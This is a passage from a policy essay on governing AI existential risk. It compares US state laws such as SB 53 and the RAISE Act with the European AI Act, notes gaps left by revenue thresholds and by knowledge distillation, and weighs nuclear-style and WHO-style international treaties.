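Regulation can protect large companies by imposing costs that smaller competitors can't afford. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a 2023 paper by Michael Frank for the Washington think tank CSIS, warned against such "regulatory moats". The state laws largely avoid this by reserving their costly duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to the large ones. The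 objection is stronger against the European rules, which have no revenue threshold. A small company that trained a very large model would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

The revenue threshold creates a different problem, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train an extremely capable model without having to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. A dangerous model could also fall below the computing threshold, because developers can train a cheap model on the output of an expensive one, which is called knowledge distillation. The original RAISE Act covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to National Law Review, but the amended definition depends only on computing power.

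Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 for being hard to update. A state department must recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's new office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements by itself. That flexibility is useful for a technology that changes monthly, though it gives more power to unelected officials.

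Frank also argued that the European law addressed the wrong hazard. He wrote that its supporters considered discrimination a greater threat than extinction, and that sorting uses of AI by risk would do little to prevent a catastrophe. That was a fair criticism of the draft he was discussing, but the final Act of 2024 added the systemic-risk duties, and its introductory text mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Frank thought even a small existential risk deserved attention, and compared it to the risk from asteroids, which NASA spends about $150 million a year finding and tracking. That comparison supports a modest law, which is what most of these governments have passed.

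### Rules for more than one country

A state law or a voluntary American accord cannot bind a developer that operates entirely elsewhere. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in Time, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In an earlier statement from The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson said that AI safety could not be left to voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries, and called for binding rules agreed worldwide. The White House accord is the kind of agreement she objected to, and only one country takes part in it.

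The five questions have different answers for their two precedents. Under the nuclear treaties, inspectors check, before any harm occurs, that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Copying that system for AI would require strong evidence for premise 2, because it would be intrusive and governments would have to give up some control over a technology they value. Inspectors would also need something to inspect that is as hard to hide as a uranium plant, most likely large computing centres.

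The rules on infectious disease demand much less. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak might be an international emergency, but the WHO cannot order it to close a border or a laboratory. An AI treaty like this would resemble a global SB 53, and would work only if dangerous systems gave some warning. A government could support such a treaty without believing that civilisation is fragile, but to agree to nuclear-style inspections it would need to accept more of the fragility argument, or a separate argument about superintelligence.
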